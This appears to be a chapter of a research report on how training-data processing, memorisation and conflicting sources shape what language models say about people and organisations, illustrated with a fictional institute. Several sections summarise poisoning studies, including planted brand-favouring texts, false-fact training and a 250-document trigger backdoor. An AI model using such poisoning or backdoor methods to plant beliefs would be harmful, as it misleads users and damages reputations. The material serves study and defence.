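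Developers remove most exact copies. Ettinger and colleagues found that 67% of the web documents that passed their filtering rules were exact duplicates. They then removed near-duplicates, such as pages that differed only in their headers, which cut the remainder by 23%. From each group they kept the most recently crawled document, so a corrected page can replace an older version. Finally, they removed long passages that recurred across pages, leaving at least one copy of each. A site that mirrors the Tellwick article word for word would therefore add little to Olmo 3. *The Common Pile v0.1* removes a document only if it shares over 90% of its 20-token sequences with another, so copies with more changes may remain. It also drew on about 330,000 wikis outside Wikimedia, although processing reduced their text from 437.5 gigabytes to 13.7.

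Quotations and paraphrases are harder to remove. Suppose the Wikipedia article calls Tellwick "widely discredited". Two bloggers quote the phrase, a journalist rewords it and a student summarises the article for a study site. Each wrote a different document, so a deduplication program would normally keep all five texts, including the Wikipedia article. This is circular sourcing inside the training data, and the model learns the one claim five times. If version i has probability sᵢ of surviving, and the developer includes it rᵢ times, the expected number of times the model reads the claim is

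E = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + … + sₖrₖ

for k versions. A claim that many people repeat in their own words can thus outweigh a better-supported claim that appears once, even after thorough deduplication.

Some developers now also train on copies of web pages that a language model has rewritten in cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues planted claims that one company was better than a similar one, then asked a model to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. The claim survived in 65.3% of 300 documents. Such rewriting presumably also removes the sarcasm, spelling mistakes and usernames that could have helped a reader recognize the claim as one commenter's opinion. If the developer trains on both the original and the rewrite, a claim that survives appears twice in the training data.

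### Does Wikipedia get extra weight?

The last step is mixing, in which developers decide how much of each source to include and how often to repeat it. Some mixes of Dolma, the Allen Institute's earlier training collection, counted Wikipedia twice.

Olmo 3's developers neither favoured nor penalised Wikipedia in the pretraining data. Ettinger and colleagues report that Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks supplied 2.51 billion of the 5.93 trillion tokens in the pretraining mix, or 0.04%, which was also their share of the available pool. The developers used about two thirds of the 3.69 billion tokens available from the two sites. They did favour some web pages, repeating those with the highest quality scores in each topic up to seven times. A high-scoring blog post about Tellwick could therefore appear about ten times as often as the Wikipedia article it quotes. The model may have seen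 more Wikipedia text than this, because Common Crawl also contains copies of Wikipedia pages. Some developers remove those pages from the crawl to avoid counting them twice, but Ettinger and colleagues don't mention doing so.

*The Common Pile v0.1* describes a training mixture in which text from Wikimedia's wikis, repeated six times, makes up 8.6% of the tokens, about two hundred times its share in Olmo 3. The developers trained a second model on the whole mixture twice, so the Wikimedia text appeared about twelve times in that model's main training stage. Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, makes up another 13.5% of the mixture. These shares are probably large because the developers used only openly licensed text, which excludes most of the web and leaves the remaining good sources to supply more of the total. The 8.6% also includes talk pages and sister projects such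 as Wiktionary, so the share for Wikipedia articles alone is smaller.

Pretraining shares also exclude text used in later training. After pretraining, Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on another 100 billion tokens of selected text, a stage they call midtraining. About 3.0 billion of these tokens came from Wikipedia passages that a language model had turned into reading-comprehension questions and answers. That is more than the 2.51 billion tokens of Wikipedia and Wikibooks text in all of pretraining.

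Reddit supplied nearly twice as much, at 5.9% of the midtraining mix. To improve the model's exam performance, the developers chose forums with academic content and had a language model turn posts and their comments into multiple-choice questions. In a trial, this raised the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by about three points. But the conversion could turn somebody's remark that Tellwick "has no standing in the field" into the correct answer to a question, with nothing to show that it was one person's opinion. The restriction to academic forums probably excludes most quarrels about small institutes. Still, Ettinger and colleagues cite evidence that models memorise most strongly near the end of training, so a comment that did get in at this stage might have more effect than its size suggests.

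### Licensing deals

In 2024, Reddit signed agreements that gave Google and OpenAI direct access to its posts and comments, and it began to block most other crawlers. A company with such a deal doesn't need to crawl Reddit and extract the comments, so Graf and colleagues' figure of 71.9% would not apply. The company can also receive votes and the structure of each thread in a clean form, but it still decides which threads to filter out and how much weight to give the rest. The deals may give someone who dominates a small Reddit forum more influence on the models of companies with access than on those of companies without it.

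Wikipedia's case is different because its licence already lets anyone copy and reuse the text, subject to conditions such as giving credit. The Wikimedia Foundation sells fast, well-structured access through Wikimedia Enterprise to companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. These customers mostly pay for convenience and up-to-date text. A company could receive an edit to the Tellwick article soon after somebody makes it, instead of waiting for the next dump. This probably matters more for chatbots that look things up while answering than for training, which happens only occasionally. Fast access can spread a correction sooner, but it can also spread vandalism that stays up for only an hour.

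### What is unknown about closed models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the training data mixes behind their leading models, so outsiders don't know how much weight these companies give Wikipedia, whether they include talk pages, which filters they use on forums, or whether licensed Reddit threads go into training, search or both. Graf and colleagues warn that the large companies' own crawlers may differ from Common Crawl in how widely and how often they collect pages. The open collections are a weak guide, since two of them differ two-hundredfold in their share of wiki text.

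Wettig and colleagues mention one indirect method, which estimates the mix of a private collection from the model's tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. It can reveal broad proportions, such as how much of the data is computer code, but not whether a company trained on one particular thread about Tellwick. To learn that, an outsider would have to test what the finished model has retained from the thread.

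## What models memorise about people and organisations

A model that trained on a forum thread about the fictional Tellwick Institute may have retained the thread's wording, its facts or only its attitude. Suppose a critic wrote there, "Tellwick withdrew its flagship report and never properly apologised." If the model can reproduce that sentence, it has memorised it verbatim. It may instead have learned the fact, and state in new words that Tellwick once withdrew a report. Or it may have picked up the critic's attitude, and tend to begin any description of Tellwick with its mistakes. That tendency can build up from many texts, so nobody could trace it to a single sentence.

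### How researchers test for memorisation

To test for verbatim memorisation, a researcher gives the model the opening of a passage and checks whether the model reproduces the rest. Outsiders can try this on a commercial chatbot, as Waight and colleagues did with phrases from Chinese state media. A more sensitive test uses the model's loss on the passage, which is the negative of the average log probability per token described earlier. A low loss means the model assigns the text a high probability. If the loss on the critic's post is lower than on similar posts not in the training data, the model has retained something from the post, even if it would never write it out.

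In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) compared tests of memorisation by training models on ordinary web text to which they had added biographies, chats, exam questions and passages from books and Wikipedia. They chose at random which texts to insert and how often, from once to 256 times. In a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, inserting a Wikipedia passage four times had a detectable effect on the loss, but extraction showed no effect below 16 copies.

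Even a good test can miss what a model has learned, because a model may link two facts in one direction but not the other. The inserted chats had usernames. When Wei and colleagues gave a model a username and ten possible personalities, it did little better than chance. When they gave it the personality and ten usernames, the best model was right 34% of the time for chats it had seen 64 times, compared with 10% by chance. They therefore treat all their results as lower bounds on what the models memorised.

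Developers can also train a model not to recite its training texts. Apertus, an open model, was trained with a method that skips some tokens when correcting the model's predictions. *Apertus* (2025) reports no verbatim memorisation, even of texts the model was trained on 128 times. Such a model can presumably still learn that Tellwick withdrew a report, since learning the fact doesn't require memorising the exact sentence.

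For facts, a researcher can make the right answer compete with wrong ones. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, took 200 people from Wikidata, a public database of facts, half of them prominent online and half not. Staufer wrote statements about five facts for each person, such as occupation and birthplace, in eleven wordings, and compared the true answer with 100 false ones. A model might rate "was born in Moscow" as probable for anyone with a Russian-sounding name, so Staufer also tried made-up names that resembled the real one. With the settings used in the study, the score of an answer v simplifies to

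score(v) = log P(statement with the real name and v) − average of log P(same statement with a similar name and v)

If the true answer scores highest, the model has connected it with that person and not merely with the sound of the name.

Measured memorisation depends heavily on wording. Llama 3.1 8B scored 38.8% for well-known people under strict scoring across all the wordings, but over 80% when Staufer counted a fact as memorised if any one wording succeeded. The name in the question also matters. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) tests the same facts with several names for each subject, because a model may connect a fact with one form of a name and not another. A model might mention the withdrawn report when a user asks about "the Tellwick Institute" but not when the user asks about "Tellwick Research".

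Framing is the hardest kind of memorisation to test because there is no passage for the model to complete. Researchers have to compare descriptions from a model trained on the writer's texts with those from a model trained without them, which outsiders can't do for commercial models.

### What makes a model remember

According to *FictionalQA* (2025), Carlini and other researchers found from 2019 onwards that repeating a text in training makes a model more likely to reproduce it. Later studies found that removing duplicates from training data reduces memorisation, and that larger models memorise more after fewer repetitions. In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues found that models answer questions about a subject more accurately when more training documents mention it.

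Wei and colleagues add that the effect of repetition depends on the size of the whole training collection. The same number of copies had a weaker effect in models trained on 500 billion tokens than in those trained on 100 billion. If only the ratio mattered, 16 copies in 100 billion tokens would correspond to 2,400 copies in the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 3. This is a very rough guide, because leading commercial models are much larger than the ones in the experiment and should need fewer copies.

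When a text appears in training also affects how well a model memorises it. When Wei and colleagues inserted texts only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had forgotten them. Texts inserted only in the last quarter were easier to extract than texts spread throughout. *Apertus* reports a hint of the opposite, since book passages from the first nine trillion tokens apparently left a stronger trace than those from the next three trillion. The effect of order may be different in very long training runs.

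Rewording a text does not protect against memorisation, and may strengthen it. Wei and colleagues trained models on either exact copies or paraphrases of invented biographies. At high repetition, the larger model was better at supplying a person's details from the name alone when it had been trained on paraphrases. In circular sourcing, models may therefore learn more from the reworded versions of a claim that survive deduplication than from the exact copies that it removes.

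How well known the subject is also matters. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, without web search, and checked whether the references were real, accurate and relevant. For 16 of the models, this formula explained about 60% of the variation in quality, measured from 0 to 1:

quality = σ(1.48 · log₁₀ P + 0.46 · log₁₀ S − 5.19)

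P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. S stands in for how often the topic appears in the training data, which the researchers couldn't see. For a model with 405 billion parameters, the formula gives 0.36 for a topic with 40 works and 0.72 for one with 100,000.

Smith and colleagues' explanation is that a model has to store more facts than it has dimensions, so the facts overlap and interfere with one another. With N dimensions, two unrelated facts typically overlap by about 1/√N, so a larger model has less interference. A fact that appears often leaves a strong enough signal to stand out. The data fit this explanation but don't prove it, because the researchers couldn't vary a topic's frequency themselves.

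The pattern for people is similar but less consistent. Llama 3.1 8B's strict score in Staufer's test was 38.8% for well-known people and 22.4% for lesser-known ones. The larger 70B version did slightly worse on the lesser-known group, at 18.7%, so size doesn't always help. Fame seems to help models recall facts more than exact wording. Wei and colleagues found that models memorised passages from popular books only slightly better than passages from obscure ones, if at all.

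A distinctive name should help too. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, asked models to pick out the names of people, places and foods from Arabic and English texts. The models did best with names that appeared roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times in a large web collection. They did worse with very rare names and with very common ones, many of which are ordinary words in Arabic. The dish name "makloube", for example, also means "flipped". The test measured reading rather than memory, but a model may well connect facts about "Tellwick" more easily than facts about a charity called "Progress".

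### A politician and a small charity

Suppose the training data contain 100,000 documents about a politician and 40 about Tellwick, and one critic wrote 25 of the documents about each. The critic's share is 0.025% for the politician and 62.5% for Tellwick. If all of the critic's documents and a third of everyone else's are negative, the critic raises the negative share from 33.33% to 33.35% for the politician and from 33% to 75% for Tellwick. Even if 15 different people wrote the other 15 documents about Tellwick, and all 40 are equally long, the effective number of authors is only 2.5.

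One writer should therefore have far more influence on how a model describes the smaller subject. This inference assumes that a model's description roughly follows the balance of the texts. A direct test would keep the number of documents about a subject fixed and vary how many one author wrote. Wei and colleagues came close with their random insertions, but they varied the number of copies, not any author's share.

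Forty documents may, however, be too few for the model to remember anything about Tellwick, in which case the critic has little influence on it and the model either declines to answer or makes something up. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents to instil a false claim. But Wei and colleagues found that a single copy of a trivia question could raise a model's accuracy on such questions, at least with 100 billion tokens of training text. The most exposed subjects are probably those with just enough coverage for a model to remember them, most of it by one or two people. As models grow, more little-covered subjects should fall into this group.

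### An encyclopedia written from memory

Most tests cover only facts that a researcher thought to ask about. *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, March 2026) instead had models write an entire encyclopedia without looking anything up, starting with the American engineer Vannevar Bush. For each subject, the model proposed section headings, wrote the article and marked names that might deserve their own articles. Software merged different spellings, the model removed generic terms such as "engineer", and a further check caught duplicates such as "Deutschland" and "Germany". The remaining names became the next subjects.

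OpenAI's GPT-5-mini wrote about a million articles in this way, and a DeepSeek model and a Llama model wrote about 120,000 each. Smaller collections on particular topics brought the total to about 1.3 million, including articles on specialised subjects such as the forum LessWrong. All three models started from Vannevar Bush, but only 7.3% of the subjects in equal-sized collections appeared in all three. A small institute that one model can describe at length may not appear in another's articles.

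To check the articles, another model extracted up to ten factual claims from each article in a sample. It then compared them with evidence found by searching only for the subject's name, so the article couldn't influence which evidence turned up. It labelled each claim as supported, refuted or, if the evidence didn't settle the matter, insufficient. A human reviewer agreed with 87.9% of 99 verdicts based on Wikipedia.

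Wikipedia covered the subjects of 567 articles in a random sample of 1,000 written by GPT-5-mini. It supported 68.4% of the claims in those articles, contradicted 1.2% and left 30.5% undecided. For the other 433 subjects, Saeed and Razniewski used a vetted list of other websites, which had usable evidence on 311. Those sites supported 57.6% of the claims and left 41.8% undecided.

An undecided claim may still be true. *LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), a second paper, from September, presents the public website, where visitors can inspect 20,092 checked claims about 2,010 subjects. In the article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Wikipedia supported four of the ten claims and left six undecided, but other websites supported five of those six. If the verdicts are right, between 68.4% and almost 99% of GPT-5-mini's claims about subjects on Wikipedia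 are true.

That range is too wide to show how often the model invents things. The undecided share rose from 4% for subjects one link away from Vannevar Bush to 43% for those six links away, while the refuted share stayed at 2% or below. The March paper takes this to mean that the model has memorised facts that the evidence doesn't cover. The September paper more cautiously allows that many undecided claims could be plausible inventions. This caution is justified because reference works seldom list things that didn't happen. If the model gave Tellwick's director an imaginary award, Wikipedia would almost certainly not contradict it, so the claim would count as undecided.

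### Contested topics and political personas

Saeed and Razniewski also had the models write about the US civil rights movement and Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia, with ancient Babylon as a less contested comparison. Controversy did not make the articles less accurate. The average share of refuted claims stayed below 3% for every model and topic. For GPT-5-mini, the share of undecided claims was about 11% for civil rights, 19% for Babylon and 23% for Dutch colonisation. This suggests that how well Wikipedia covers a topic matters more than how contested it is.

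The models wrote each set of articles three times, under instructions to be scientifically neutral, left-leaning or conservative. Saeed and Razniewski measured framing by counting words from 24 fixed lists. Of 648 comparisons between versions, 37 showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests. On Dutch colonisation, the left-leaning versions used words such as "exploitation" and "plunder" 5.6 more times per thousand words than the conservative ones, which used more words about development. On civil rights, the left-leaning versions gave more space to Malcolm X and the conservative ones to Abraham Lincoln. But precision, the share of decided claims that the evidence supported, differed by at most 3.6 percentage points between any two versions.

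The word lists are crude. The largest difference, 10.3 words per thousand, came from articles about *One Piece*, a Japanese pirate comic whose plot deals heavily with freedom and tyranny. The instructions also told the models which themes to stress, so the experiment doesn't show what slant they have without instructions. It does show that a model can change its framing substantially while a fact-checker finds almost the same error rate. If a critic's writing had tilted a model's description of Tellwick, this kind of check could miss it.

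### False claims that nobody wrote

Suppose a chatbot falsely says that Tellwick lost its charity registration in 2021. The claim may be inherited, meaning that somebody wrote it and the model learned it. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark of false statements by models, doesn't count such a claim as a hallucination, because the training data support it. The model may instead have invented the claim, in which case no author is responsible for it.

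Even a language model trained on error-free data can be expected to invent some facts. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proves this for arbitrary facts, meaning those that can't be inferred from other facts. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 correct statements of when charities were founded, and 300 of them are the only mention of that charity's founding year. By a statistical estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, the share of items seen exactly once approximates the chance that the next item will be new. A model whose probabilities match the real frequencies must therefore assign about 30% of its probability to founding years that weren't in the training data. Nothing in the data shows which of those are right, so about 30% of the founding years the model generates will be wrong.

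*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) extends the argument to questions and answers. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears so often in their training data, but they are unreliable on a birthday that appears only in one obituary. Post-training can reduce the problem by teaching a model to say that it doesn't know. Still, models are most likely to make things up about the same subjects that are most exposed to a single writer.

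Models' inventions often follow a pattern, which can make them look sourced. In the tests by Smith and colleagues, one small model gave nine references on political science, and eight were the same real book with different publication years. Another model listed a first author named Smith in all 24 topics. A model might similarly write that Tellwick "has faced questions about its funding", because articles about research institutes often say so. Repeating the question might not reveal the invention, since the model could follow the same pattern every time.

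A model can also produce a false account from accurate sources by combining facts about different people. Saeed and Razniewski found that Grokipedia had merged three men called Martin Schmidt into one article, and a politician with a basketball player in another. Grokipedia probably retrieves sources when generating articles, so these errors may not come from memory, but a model working from memory can make the same mistake.

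A researcher can search a model's training data to find out whether a claim is inherited. *HALoGEN* (2025) did this for false statements from 14 models, but many of their developers hadn't released the training data, so it searched other public collections. For most commercial chatbots, Tellwick's director couldn't establish whether the critic was the source of a false accusation. The search also becomes less informative over time. If somebody publishes the chatbot's answer and a later model trains on it, the invented claim will have a source in that model's training data.

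## How training settles conflicting accounts

When a claim about a small institute has a source, other sources may contradict it. Suppose 100 people have written about Tellwick. One critic has published 50 documents that call it discredited, and the other 99 people have each published one that calls it respected. The critic is 1% of the writers but wrote 34% of the documents (50 of 149).

Pretraining depends on the documents, however many or few people wrote them. A simple way to express this is to treat a collection of text as a mixture of its authors:

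p(x) = Σ πₐ · p(x | a)

p(x) is the probability of finding the text x in the collection, p(x | a) is the probability that author a would write x, and πₐ is that author's share of all the text. The sum runs over all authors. If the documents are equally long, πₐ is 0.34 for the critic and just under 0.007 for everyone else. The collection has 100 authors, but the effective number is about 8.5.

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) explains that pretraining brings a model's probabilities closer to those of the collection of documents it is trained on. If every document contains the words "The Tellwick Institute is widely", followed by "discredited" 34% of the time and "respected" 66% of the time, a model that matched the collection perfectly would continue those words in the same proportions.

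### Separate voices

The model need not blend the two accounts into a lukewarm average, because guessing who wrote a text makes the rest of it easier to predict. Given the text so far, c, the probability that author a wrote it is

P(a | c) = πₐ · p(c | a) / p(c)

Suppose a text begins "This so-called institute", and the critic is ten times as likely as anyone else to begin a text that way. The probability that the critic wrote it then rises from 34% to (50 × 10) / (50 × 10 + 99), or 83%. A model that has learned this pattern will mostly continue in the critic's voice. In the same way, a hostile question might lead the model to give the critic's account, and a friendly question might lead it to give the admirers' account.

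Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested this by training a small neural network on 10,000 artificial encyclopedia articles. A third of the imaginary authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another set, and the rest believed both, including the contradictions. Each article listed ten statements by one author, without saying which kind of author it was. Of the articles the network then generated, 31% fitted the first kind of author, 33% fitted the second, and the rest mixed the two sets as the third kind did. A simple classifier that read the network's internal state partway through an article could identify the kind of author 98% of the time. So a pretrained model may be able to continue either side's text without having a consistent belief about Tellwick.

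A chatbot usually speaks in one voice. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* argues that post-training removes much of a model's flexibility to adopt other voices. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a hypothesis that post-training assembles the assistant's character from fragments of many speakers in the training data, and that the assistant inherits its values from them. If that is right, an author's share of the training text doesn't determine how much that author influences the assistant. Assistants write more like encyclopedias than like quarrelsome forums, so a critic who edits Wikipedia might have more influence than one who posts comments, but this is a guess.

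### What breaks a tie

Even when two accounts take up equal amounts of text, a model may favour one. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In some collections the errors were random. In others they all followed a single false rule. Krestnikov then calculated

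share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(falseᵢ))

where the sum covers every wrong solution that the program generating the errors could have produced. A model that only copied frequencies would score 50%.

When the incorrect solutions in the training data contained random errors, a model with 86 million parameters assigned 59% of the probability to the correct solutions. When the incorrect solutions all followed one false rule, the figure was 49%, so the truth had no advantage. Models with up to 3.08 billion parameters showed the same contrast. Models preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons when it made up 60% of the training examples, and in 90% when it made up 80%.

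Krestnikov first reported a larger advantage for the truth, using the common method of comparing the correct solution with one wrong solution at a time. This method is misleading. If the errors take twelve forms, each form gets only about a twelfth of their combined probability, so the correct solution beats each one even if the errors together are just as probable. Krestnikov has withdrawn several claims from the first version. It remains unclear which consistent errors survive, since the truth did gain an advantage over one false rule of a different design.

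The same arithmetic could help a prolific critic. Suppose only 30 of the 99 other writers call Tellwick "widely respected", while 25 call it "widely cited", 24 "widely known" and 20 "widely read". "Discredited" is now the most probable next word, although two thirds of the documents use a different word. A chatbot that always chose the most probable word would say "discredited" every time.

Style can also affect which account a model favours. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, gave Llama 2 7B ten short biographies of each of 1,000 invented people. For each person, five biographies in one style contradicted five in another. The model favoured newspaper-style details over social media ones in 60.7% of tests, and well-spelled biographies over badly spelled ones in 59.5%, where 50% would mean no preference. The model is old, but in another model family that the researchers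 tested, the preference for newspaper style grew with size.

Li and colleagues suggest that models learn to favour the kinds of text that usually agree with the rest of the data. To test this, they attributed claims to made-up newspapers. When one newspaper's claims usually matched other texts, the model favoured that newspaper in new disputes. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found a similar preference for institutional sources in text that models read while answering, though repetition could reverse it.

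A source's standing seems to matter less when nothing in the new text contradicts it. Slocum and colleagues trained models on documents that all supported the same false claim, and found that training worked best when the documents were consistent with one another and stated the claim directly. Making the documents look realistic helped much less, and it made little difference which people and institutions they cited. One persistent writer can easily be consistent and repeat a claim directly, but fifty people who comment once each will probably do neither.

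### How the effect grows with the amount of text

Developers sometimes update a finished model by continuing its pretraining on new text. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) did this to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using texts about 52 well-established facts. The texts imitated encyclopedias, news reports, forum posts and other formats, and some gave a plausible wrong answer, for example that hockey players hit a ball instead of a puck.

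When 10% of the training texts were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. At 50%, they gave it 27–33% of the time, and at 90% or more, they gave it over 55% of the time, peaking at about 64%. Typically another 25–35% of answers were unclear, and that share changed little, so the false answers mostly replaced correct ones. Among the clear answers, the share that was false roughly matched the share of false training texts, as the mixture formula would predict.

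During training, the models kept their original preferences for long stretches and then switched quickly. When all the texts were false, the shift became visible after about 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps. The switches may look abrupt partly because the measure counts a fact as flipped as soon as the false answer becomes even slightly more probable than the true one. If the switches really are abrupt, a critic's writing could accumulate for a long time without visibly affecting a model's answers.

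These conditions are severe because the update trained the models only on texts about those facts. The models also scored much lower on a test of common sense afterward, so some of the wrong answers may reflect general damage.

The experiment by Graf and colleagues is closer to real pretraining and more directly about reputation. They trained models with between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters on ordinary web text, and added short texts that favoured one company over a rival: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. Each text gave a reason, such as comfort or safety. Each run used 40 of these texts, which made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens. They then tested whether the model gave new statements favouring the chosen company a higher probability than the same statements with the names swapped. Finally, they post-trained each model on chat and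 safety examples that contained none of the planted text.

The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, these models favored the chosen company than models of the same size trained without the planted texts.

| Parameters | Before post-training: 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | After post-training: 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
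| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

Before post-training, increasing the amount of planted text a hundredfold raised the effect in the largest model only from 11.2 to 19.0 points. After post-training, at the highest rate of planted text, less than 15% of the effect remained in the two largest models, compared with about 40% in the smallest. At the lower rates, between about 13% and 21% remained in the two largest.

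Even these small percentages can involve a lot of repetition. The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so the lowest rate, 0.001%, amounts to 520,000 tokens. If each of the 40 texts was about 50 tokens long, the model trained on each one about 260 times at that rate and about 26,000 times at the highest. Deduplication would remove most of these copies, but not 260 different comments that made the same point. The smallest model trained on far less data, so at the lowest rate it was given each text only about 13 times. This could explain why the effect at that rate grew with model size.

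The planted texts in the table looked like chat transcripts, with labels for the user and the assistant. Plain questions and answers without labels, which are more like what people write in comments, shifted the largest model by 18.2 points at the highest rate before post-training and by −0.3 points afterwards. This does not establish that post-training erases a commenter's influence. The test used only 20 statements for each pair of companies, so noise could mask small effects, and post-training may have hidden the preference without removing it.

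### Why 250 documents don't change an opinion

Discussions of data poisoning often cite a much smaller number, 250 documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They added documents in which a trigger, a particular string of characters, came just before a long run of gibberish. A hundred such documents were not enough, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and to write normally otherwise. Behaviour that appears only after a trigger is called a backdoor. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens.

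A writer's influence on what a model says depends on their share of the text that follows a given context. The attacker had written everything that followed the trigger, so the rest of the training data, up to 260 billion tokens, contained no competing continuation. Anyone who wants to change the answer to "Is Tellwick respected?" has to compete with everything else written about Tellwick, so the attack doesn't show that 250 documents would change what a model generally says about Tellwick, or about anything else that other people have written about.

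A backdoor is also supposed to leave ordinary answers unchanged, whereas a change of opinion has to appear in them, however users word the question. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says the finding concerns simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German.

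The result may still matter for very obscure subjects. If the critic had written nearly everything about Tellwick, the institute's name would work somewhat like a trigger, and a large amount of other training data might offer little protection. The Hubble experiments on memorisation suggest otherwise, since models memorised a text less well when the same number of copies appeared in a larger collection. The results may differ because gibberish is easier to learn than a fact about someone.

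### What kind of text moves a model most

One critic might write "Tellwick is a disgrace", while another describes how the institute came to withdraw its report. Brazilek and Dunn (2026), in *Assert, don't describe*, made a similar comparison with writing about animal welfare. They wrote 1,000 pairs of short passages, 100 for each of ten features of style. Each pair covered the same scene but differed in one feature, such as whether the writer used moral words. They trained Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on 100 passages at a time. They tested the models on 50 questions, each with one answer that favoured animal welfare and one that acknowledged the concern but reached a different conclusion. The score was the difference between the two answers' average log probabilities per token.

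In the smaller model, confident claims raised the score by 0.192 compared with tentative ones, and moral vocabulary raised it by 0.174 compared with neutral wording. Hedging lowered it by 0.142 and concrete sensory description by 0.064. Writing in the first person made no significant difference. Nine of the ten effects had the same direction in the larger model, but several were much weaker. The effect of confident claims fell to 0.013, which was not statistically significant.

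Brazilek and Dunn conclude that models learn a position from text that asserts it, while text that describes a scene teaches them only about that scene. If this holds for reputations, an overall verdict on Tellwick would affect a model more than a careful account of what happened. But their evidence for this explanation is mixed. Both models already favoured animal welfare on 48 of the 50 questions, and most of the training lowered the smaller model's score, so the advantage of assertive text was often only that it lowered the score less. Some of the passages took no position on animal welfare, such as one praising a crew member's "impressive quick action" in freeing a trapped animal, so the models may have picked up a general tone rather than a position.

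Text can also convey an attitude without stating it. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters on brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. The reactions expressed six beliefs about oneself, such as being incapable or lovable, with about 343 reactions per belief, and almost never named the belief. When asked about other things, such as why an event had happened or what they would do next, the models chose the answer that matched their trained belief 14–24 percentage points more often than before training.

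The effect also appeared in unrelated tasks. When asked factual questions whose answers they knew, models that had learned from an "incapable" person's reactions replied "I don't know" roughly three to six times as often as models trained on the opposite belief. A forum user who greets each of Tellwick's reports with "here we go again" might similarly convey the belief that Tellwick is incompetent without ever saying so.

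The size of the shift depended on how the reactions were presented. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was 22.0 points when they were the model's own replies, 16.5 when they were the thoughts of someone called Sam, and 11.2 when they were examples on a worksheet. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the model producing the reactions as its own replies, not to the word "I". That fits Brazilek and Dunn's results, which showed no first-person effect. A forum comment in pretraining is someone else's text, so it would probably have less effect than the same words in a post-training example.

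Mixed opinions also weakened the effect. When Wu and colleagues replaced some of the replies with ones that expressed a different belief, the trained belief stood out less than when they used neutral replacements. Text from a few writers who disagree with the critic might therefore protect Tellwick more than the same amount of neutral text.

Small amounts of post-training text may have very large effects. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models from different developers for 20,000 stories, and 88.3% of the stories contained at least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "lighthouse" and "clockmaker". In the post-training data of one of the models, Olmo 3, only 3,053 of 78,958 stories (3.8%) contained any of these words, and the words were rarer still in its pretraining data. Stories with these words made up 3.0% of the stories in the first stage of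 post-training and 10.9% in the last.

Hamilton and Mimno suspect, but didn't test, that post-training steered the models away from the many stories with adult content or copyrighted characters and towards the few safe ones that remained. If something similar happens with reputations, post-training could amplify a minority account as easily as it suppressed the texts that Graf and colleagues planted. A wiki editor can't normally write post-training examples, but could influence them if a developer generates them from wiki or forum text.

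### From small models to real reputations

Most of these models are much smaller than leading commercial ones, and extrapolating from any one experiment would be risky because the trend with size differs between them. Graf and colleagues found that post-training removed more of the effect in larger models, and Brazilek and Dunn's larger model mostly moved less. But Wu and colleagues found one of their largest shifts, 23.9 points, in a model with 70 billion parameters, and the model that Churina and colleagues misled most often was their largest.

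Conflicting accounts may affect a model differently when their subject is invented rather than real. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, gave models two conflicting biographies of each of 1,000 invented people, as well as conflicting texts about real subjects. In the final layers of the network, probability spread to the competing answers. The researchers then tried to change the answer by copying in the internal activity of a model that had read only one version. At one late layer of GPT-2 XL, this changed 21% of the answers about invented people but only 9% of those about real subjects. Parts of the network that specialised in just one of the competing facts were far more common for invented people. Knowledge of real subjects is probably spread more widely through a model, which may make it harder to change.

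Still, prior knowledge is not dependable protection. Churina and colleagues found that common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones.

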